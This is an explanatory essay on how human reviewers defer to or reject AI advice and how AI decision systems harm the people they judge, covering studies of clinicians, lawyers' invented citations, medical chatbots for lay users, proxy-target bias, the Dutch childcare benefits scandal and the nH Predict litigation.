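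A reviewer and a system can make the same mistake because the case is hard for both, as well as because the reviewer defers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors in Spain held with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8 per cent of cases where they could see its suggestion and 38.8 per cent where they could not.

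The 17-percentage-point difference is the best estimate of deference in this study, although it was not statistically significant. Counting every match as automation bias would have more than tripled the estimate. One of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the team chose unusually difficult cases, so a hospital should not use either percentage unadjusted in its fault tree. It could estimate deference among its own reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their work.

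When the reviewer and the system both get a case wrong, the remedy depends on the cause. If the reviewer is deferring to the system, the hospital could hide its answer until she has formed her own. If the case is hard for both of them, hiding the answer won't help, and she needs another test or a colleague with different expertise.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) carried out what Sánchez considers the clearest experiment on automation bias in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, and the radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had produced it, although the researchers had only simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct grade this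 often:

| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three levels of experience did almost equally well. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the system got right would therefore learn little about who could catch the system's mistakes.

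These figures probably do not apply directly to a screening clinic. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the radiologists' answers. Radiologists in a clinic may be less watchful because errors are rare but more careful because a patient could die, so they could do better or worse than those in the experiment. The gap between the columns also overstates the harm if correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Every mammogram had a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone.

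A newer experiment found a greater benefit from training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents early in their training recommended the right management in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, did so in 90.7 and 89.3 per cent of cases respectively.

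The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. An advanced resident who read a description of an obviously suspicious lump could see that a low estimate made no sense. Advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had to interpret images themselves, which may have given them weaker grounds for rejecting a suggestion. Experience may protect a reviewer mainly against errors that contradict something she can see clearly. With only ten residents in each group, the difference between the experiments could also be partly due to chance.

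The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that people under time pressure depended more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

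### Explanations

If a system explained its answers, a reviewer might spot bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 clinicians, although AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572. The clinicians came from hospitals in 13 US states and read case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were failing. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

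They first answered two cases without AI and were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw cases with predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also received an explanation based on the X-ray. Their accuracy was:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

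With the biased model, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians were still about nine points less accurate than they had been without AI. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so some may have had no reason to study the explanations critically.

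Sánchez argues that such explanations are open to doubt because many methods calculate them after the prediction and only approximate what the model computed. Different methods can even give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A neat explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking the system's answer easy compared with doing the task alone. If a renewal system cited a hospital letter of 3 May that instructed the patient to stop taking metformin, the physician could open the letter and check within a minute. A coloured patch over part of an X-ray is much less useful, because it shows her where to look but leaves her to decide whether the shadow is a tumour, which is the difficult part.

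### Physicians trained in AI literacy

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial, published in *NEJM AI*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered, among other things, how to evaluate AI output critically. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 physicians, and for the other 22 they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

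Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning:

| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The usual summary of the trial is that erroneous advice lowered scores by about 14 points. That figure is the difference in reasoning scores after adjustment by a statistical model; the unadjusted difference between the averages is 11.6 points. The 14-point figure is easy to confuse with the raw difference in top diagnoses, which is 14.4 points. The preprint gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the adjusted difference in reasoning, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure even though the trial was small.

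An average can also understate how much the errors affected individual cases. If the scores cover all six cases and the physicians did equally well on the three without errors, they must have lost an average of about 23 raw points per case on the other three.

The course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have lost more than 14 points. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians who received partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

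### Whether a wrong answer from AI is special

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has a similar effect. They argue that the aim should be calibrated reliance: following the system when it is likely to be right and questioning it when it is likely to be wrong.

Their comparison is plausible. A physician who read the wrong potassium level on a laboratory report would also do worse than one who read the right level, but this would not show a bias towards laboratories. Qazi's team did not give any physicians the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, so their results cannot show whether the source of the errors mattered.

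An experiment by Gaube and colleagues did compare sources, giving physicians the same incorrect advice attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that accuracy fell to a similar extent in both groups. This supports the reply, but other findings are mixed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* notes that some studies found that people tolerate errors less from machines than from people, while others found that they rely on machines more. The labelling experiment also found that people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors, which suggests that beliefs about the source have some influence.

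To estimate risk, a hospital that relies on a physician to catch a system's errors needs to know how many she accepts more than why she accepts them. The comparison with ordinary wrong information also leaves out scale, because a shared system can repeat one mistake at every hospital that uses it.

The right remedy depends on why professionals defer to the system. Warning them about machines might help if they trust machines too much. But if they have difficulty rejecting plausible advice from anyone, a warning will do little, and they need a quick way to check the advice.

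### The cost of rejecting correct advice

The second part of the reply, that physicians should aim for calibrated reliance, has strong support. A reviewer who distrusts the system also causes harm if she rejects its correct answers.

In the illustrative example, the deferential reviewer let through 300 of the system's 500 errors. If she also wrongly overruled 2 per cent of its 9,500 correct answers, she would add 190 errors, for a total of 490. The hospital would then pay for a review of 10,000 cases and have only ten fewer wrong decisions than if the system had acted alone. Teaching her to be more suspicious could increase the total, unless she became suspicious mainly of the wrong answers.

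Physicians sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. They didn't test these explanations, so the trial does not prove that physicians rejected good advice. Still, many must have failed to obtain or use helpful information.

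That result came from written cases that already contained the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts, so the result does not mean that physicians should accept whatever GPT-4 tells them. But the gap shows that an experiment with planted errors measures only the harm of following wrong advice, not the benefit of following correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that measured both. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

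In Jabbour's study, predictions shown without explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points from the baseline when they came from the standard model and lowered it by 11.3 when they came from the biased model. By a rough calculation, a hospital that received a mixture of such predictions would see its clinicians' average accuracy improve as long as fewer than about one in five came from the biased model. This calculation treats every diagnosis as equally important. If all the biased predictions concerned the same group of patients, clinicians would diagnose that group less accurately even if their average accuracy rose.

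The best evidence that reliance can be beneficial comes from Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The rate of cancers appearing between screening rounds, which more omission errors might have raised, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Some radiologists may well have deferred to wrong outputs, but the system's benefits seem to have outweighed any such errors, at least for the outcomes in the trial, which did not include deaths from breast cancer.

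### Accuracy cues

Physicians can judge how much to rely on a system's answers only if they have some sign of which ones may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tests one way to provide that sign. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw a two-part cue.

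One part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect an error. The other showed how three language models from different families rated the recommendation for the case at hand, with their average displayed as a number and as a coloured traffic light. Physicians with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

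This is encouraging, because a traffic light takes almost no time to read and directs the physician's attention to the doubtful cases. The trial cannot show which part of the cue helped, but the rating of the specific case seems more likely to have done so, because a statement that ChatGPT is right nine times out of ten does not help the physician identify which answers are wrong.

The planted errors may have been easier for the three rating models to detect than errors in a clinic would be. The researchers deliberately altered recommendations to make them wrong, so another model that produced the right diagnosis could detect the mistake. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the case is probably difficult or misleading, and the other models may make the same mistake. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer and have even more reason to accept it. A follow-up trial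 should therefore use ChatGPT's own errors. It should also report how often a red light led physicians to reject sound advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. A radiologist who has already graded a mammogram as suspicious will notice if the software's grade is different, and must then decide which grade is right. The drawback is that she has to do the whole task herself first.

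Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then summarised where the two analyses agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first. With conventional resources alone, the score was 75 per cent.

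The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points or more. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the choice of next steps.

This seems to contradict the advice to decide first because the system in this trial was usually better than the clinicians, so its influence usually helped. On its own, it averaged 87 per cent. Deciding first should matter more when the system is wrong, but Everett's team did not plant errors to test this. The AI's advice still did occasional damage. Among the clinicians who answered first and then revised, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

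The researchers also found that the AI's analysis was less independent when the clinician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48 per cent of the time if the AI had been given them, but only 3 per cent if it had not. A clinician could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. If a hospital wants a real second opinion from the AI, it should record the clinician's answer but withhold it from the AI until both have finished.

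### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a system for months may also become worse at the task. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used such software and in 40.4 per cent when they did not.

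Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

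One explanation is that the doctors had learned to wait for the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. But nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Suppose that 30 per cent of a centre's patients are at high risk, and that doctors find adenomas in 50 per cent of these patients and 20 per cent of the others. The overall detection rate is 29 per cent. If the doctors start using AI for half of the high-risk patients, high-risk patients will make up a smaller share of the unassisted group, and that group's detection rate will fall to about 25 per cent although no doctor has lost any skill.

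The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and still found that exposure to AI was associated with a lower detection rate. But they could adjust only for differences they had measured, and seasonal variation or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would last. Sánchez's review found no other study that measured loss of skill directly, so there is little reason yet to assume the same effect in radiologists or lawyers.

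Even if the effect is real, patients might be better off when AI is available, because it helps doctors find more adenomas. The loss of skill would harm patients when the software was unavailable or missed an adenoma that the doctor would once have noticed. It would also gradually weaken the doctor as a barrier, without any change in the software or the hospital's fault tree. A randomised study could settle much of the uncertainty by giving only some doctors the software for a year, then testing all of them without it.

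### Invented citations in court filings

Outside medicine, a lawyer who asks a language model for precedents may receive convincing quotations from cases that do not exist. If she cites the cases in a court filing without looking them up, she makes an error of commission. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

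Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total at more than 2,000 in mid-November and noted that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI counted 885 such cases in the United States and 587 that involved a lawyer. The number of decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

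Charlotin's database listed 712 cases worldwide in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. It grew by about five cases a day both before and after May. A separate Canadian database contained 284 decisions on 4 November, of which 230 involved non-existent rulings, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

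These counts do not measure how often lawyers defer to AI, because they include only filings in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Some entries record only a warning. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If lawyers prepared twice as many but were twice as careful, the count would stay the same.

The cases are still informative because a lawyer can check whether a precedent exists much more easily than a radiologist can check for a missed tumour, which should reduce over-reliance. But if a brief cites 60 precedents and each takes five minutes to find and skim, checking them all takes five hours, which could use up much of the time the lawyer hoped to save. People in the labelling experiment also corrected fewer errors when correction took extra effort.

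Some lawyers try to avoid checking AI output themselves by asking AI to do it. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which a defence lawyer filed a brief with 60 citations, 14 of them to cases that did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Three independent checks that each missed one invented case in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. Fourteen got through, so the reviews were probably far from independent, or very poor at detecting invented cases.

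The lawyer then filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026, the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Lawyers who use specialised products still need to check the answers. Many legal research tools retrieve real documents and base their answers on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article finding that such tools still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Lawyers may also check these tools' answers less carefully than ChatGPT's, because their makers sell them specifically for legal research.

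Invented cases are among the easier legal errors to discover, since the opposing lawyer and the judge can both search for them. Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. If such an argument cites real cases accurately, a search of court records will not reveal the problem, and the other side has no reason to mention it.

Judges do not always catch invented cases either. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. The State*, a criminal case involving two fabricated precedents and two misrepresented ones. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

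## Harms to lay users and to people the system decides about

Someone who asks a chatbot about her own chest pain usually cannot check the answer the way a lawyer can look up a doubtful precedent or a radiologist can reread a scan. She must also decide which facts to give the chatbot. When an insurer's software refuses a claim, the claimant may be in an even worse position, because she may not know that the software exists.

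### The Oxford experiment with lay users

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice from language models, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 per cent said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. If the chatbot wrongly reassures such a person, they may never see a professional who could correct the mistake.

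Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of this kind of use, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Working with doctors, the team, led from the University of Oxford, wrote ten scenarios that ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, for example whether to call an ambulance. Three randomly chosen groups each used one language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* report these results:

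| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other means | 47% | About 43% |

People given a model were significantly worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73 per cent of the conversations, which was less often than when they received the whole scenario. Many people who received a correct suggestion did not adopt it.

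The University of Oxford (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the models needed, and that the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that she had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told her to seek help at once. The other called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain came on, because a sudden onset suggests a bleed, but a lay user may not know that this matters.

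Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the figures for the models alone were somewhat misleading, because people with relevant expertise had probably written those queries. Her criticism affects the first row of the table but not the comparison between the other two rows, which is the firmer result. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. A person with a real headache can describe it from experience, but she may be frightened or in too much pain to type much.

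According to Science News, the three models were state of the art when the team did the study in late 2024. By the time the study appeared in February 2026, the models' makers had released better ones. The models already had the relevant medical knowledge, so more of it alone would not have helped much, but a newer model might ask better questions.

### Tests of newer models

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined whether models ask patients questions before giving advice. In July 2026 they gave four scripted cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One patient first writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions that she has diabetes and has skipped her insulin, which can be fatal. All three models answered her first message with home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illness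 or regular medicines. Across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question in 9 of 12 conversations.

The researchers then instructed the models to ask the most important questions first. None of the 12 opening replies contained early home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines at the start. With four cases and one run of each, the study can show that the problem still exists in newer models but not how common it is.

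Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 emergency cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within one or two days instead of going to an emergency department. But all 64 cases were variations on four descriptions of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

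The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four descriptions, without the variations, to six other models. The models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time with the original format and 50 per cent of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text. Every free-text error was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as not urgent enough. Across all cases, 60 per cent of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report.

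The rate of 52 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often such systems endanger people. But conditional advice has its own danger, because a frightened person told to "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" has to judge her own breathing. A nurse on the telephone could partly do this for her by listening.

None of these three studies used real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies of triage tools for patients, and all four tools used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

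### Whether lay users can spot bad advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Between 11 and 36 per cent of participants judged the inaccurate advice to be accurate, depending on the exchange. They did worst on the exchange about a headache with disturbed vision. Participants who were more confident in their understanding of health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less than others did. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

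The study is exploratory. The researchers judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician's verification, and all participants saw the exchanges in the same order. Even so, a manufacturer should not treat "the user will notice" or "the user has seen a disclaimer" as a reliable barrier in a risk file. It could instead give members of the public some wrong answers and count how many act on them.

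### Accurate predictions of the wrong target

People who never use the system that makes decisions about them cannot give it better facts or ignore its advice. They depend on its designers to have chosen the right thing to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to identify the patients with the greatest medical need, so that they could receive extra care such as more contact with nurses. Need is hard to define and measure, so the developers had trained the algorithm to predict future health spending instead. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) explains that spending seemed a reasonable substitute because ill people generally cost more. But unequal access to care in the United States means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores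 than white patients with the same needs. Obermeyer's team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm could do this harm even if it predicted spending perfectly, so checking its predictions against actual spending would not reveal the problem. Suppose two women have equally severe heart failure. One lives near a clinic and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other cannot easily take time off work, misses half her appointments and costs $6,000. A model predicts both figures to the dollar, and the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. The second woman gets no extra help, although she needs it at least as much.

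Adding more predictors can make matters worse. If the developer added the distance from each patient's home to the clinic to a less accurate model, the model would predict the second woman's low spending more precisely and be more likely to exclude her. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) analysed Obermeyer's data and concluded that, when only a substitute target is available, leaving out some predictors can make a tool both fairer and more accurate. In a guide quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on what an algorithm predicts, not on the variables it uses.

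The problem is not limited to one product. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias in models trained on a public national survey, and reduced it considerably with simple corrections. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests replacing spending with another measure of need, such as the number of chronic diseases. That is probably better, but people who rarely see a doctor may also have undiagnosed diseases. A developer could test a new target by examining a sample of patients directly, including some with low scores.

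### Unequal errors behind equal accuracy

Even with the right target, a system can make different mistakes about different people. Suppose an agency uses software to decide 1,000 claims from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 800 | 800 |
| Valid claims refused | 20 | 80 |
| Invalid claims | 200 | 200 |
| Invalid claims approved | 80 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
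| Chance that a valid claim is refused | 2.5% | 10% |

The software makes 100 errors in each group. Most of the errors in group A benefit the claimant, while most of those in group B deny claimants money they are owed. An honest claimant in group B is four times as likely to be refused as one in group A, and a report that gave only overall accuracy would not show this.

The agency could adjust the software to refuse the same share of valid claims in every group, but other differences might remain. For example, the software might refuse 5 per cent of valid claims and 80 per cent of invalid ones in every group. In a group with 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, it would refuse 45 valid claims and 80 invalid ones, so 36 per cent of its refusals would be wrong. In a group with 500 of each, it would refuse 25 valid claims and 400 invalid ones, so only 6 per cent of its refusals would be wrong.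 When the software makes mistakes and the groups differ in the share of claims that are valid, equalising one measure will usually leave another unequal.

The agency therefore has to choose between the two measures. The share of valid claims refused is more useful for protecting honest claimants, because it gives each claimant's risk of being wrongly refused. The share of refusals that are wrong is more useful for deciding how many refusals a person should recheck.

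Small samples make it hard to find such differences. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the system under-triaged 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the results were compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the system treats both groups equally. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that poor demographic data can also limit an audit, and some organisations cannot make the comparison at all for this reason.

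### Harms that an injury log leaves out

A hazard log, the list in which a manufacturer records hazards, harms and controls, will omit delay, lost income and lost work if it covers only injuries. A family that receives six months of benefit in arrears gets the full amount, but may have been evicted in the fourth month.

Being accused is another missing harm. A person whom software flags for possible fraud may have to find old receipts, explain herself to her employer or live without payments during the investigation, even if officials eventually clear her. A claimant who isn't told why she was refused is also harmed, because she can't correct a mistaken fact. And if several insurers or employers use the same model, they may all refuse the same person.

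Sebin and Karaman Sebin include delay and unequal access among the harms in their pathway. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) goes further in its adaptation of STPA, defining a loss as any case in which something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated. This definition covers accusations and lost explanations, but also justified refusals, since the claimant valued the money. The team therefore still has to say which losses are wrongful.

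### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From about 2013 it used a model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model was trained on past correct and incorrect applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

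The worst harm came from what officials did after a high score, since the score did not by itself take money from anyone. Under the prevailing reading of the law, a parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire allowance for the year. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

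Parents found it very hard to contest these decisions. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they could not have explained the score to the parent. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that the authority had almost completely blacked out. The highest administrative court also accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until 2019.

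A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

These findings do not show how much of the harm the model caused. Officials investigated some of the best-known victims as part of a check on everyone who used a particular childminding agency, without relying on the model's scores. Removing nationality from the inputs would have made the selection less discriminatory, but a parent selected at random could still have lost a year's allowance over a small gap in her paperwork. An analysis of the model's error rate alone would not have revealed the rule that imposed ruinous debts for minor discrepancies.

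### The litigation over nH Predict

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that the US insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compares a patient who is recovering in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit with earlier patients, and estimates how long she will need care there. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

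In November 2023, patients' families brought a proposed class action in Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates to stop paying for care that patients' doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the tool is wrong 90 per cent of the time, on the grounds that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals. According to the families, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, and the company relied on this. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

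The results of appeals do not establish the 90 per cent error rate. If patients appealed 0.2 per cent of 100,000 refusals and won 90 per cent of those appeals, 180 refusals would be overturned and 99,800 would never be reviewed. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all the unreviewed refusals were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is likely to be below 90 per cent. But a low appeal rate is not evidence that the refusals were right, because an ill patient of 85 may lack the strength or money to appeal.

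In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, and excused the plaintiffs from first completing the Medicare appeals process. It did not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage or how often the tool's estimates were wrong. The parties were still exchanging evidence at the start of 2026.

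A separate investigation by a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to its October 2024 report. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but the insurer also changed other parts of its review process in those years, so the figures alone are not enough to conclude that the tool caused it.

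Whatever the court decides, a tool of this kind could be designed to predict the wrong thing. How long earlier patients stayed in a nursing home may differ from how long they needed to stay. If insurers ended some of those stays too early, a model trained on them would learn to predict stays that are too short.

### Listing affected parties by decision outcome

A team can find affected parties by taking each possible outcome of a decision and asking who would bear it. For software that assesses benefit claims, the list might begin like this:

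| Outcome | People affected | Possible harm | How the agency might learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claim refused | Claimant, her children | Debt, eviction | An appeal, if she makes one |
| Valid claim delayed | Claimant, her landlord | Missed rent, costly loans | Waiting times for each group |
| Honest claimant flagged for fraud | Claimant, her partner | Stopped payments, lost reputation | Records of cleared cases |
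| Invalid claim approved | Claimant, taxpayers | A large repayment demand later | An audit, perhaps years later |
| Eligible person never selected | Someone who does not know of the help | Unmet need | A survey outside the agency's records |

The fourth row shows that an error in the claimant's favour can also hurt her. The last row covers people who, like the second woman with heart failure, never made a request and so were never refused.

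The team should then ask such people what the list omits. Menon and Rainer (2025) adapt HAZOP for this purpose in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*. Their guide words, which include "early", "late", "never", "more" and "less", describe how a system departs from what the user expects rather than from what the designer intended. For a refusal letter, "late" could prompt a claimant to point out that the letter comes after her rent is due, and "less" could prompt her to say that she expected a reason and received only a code.

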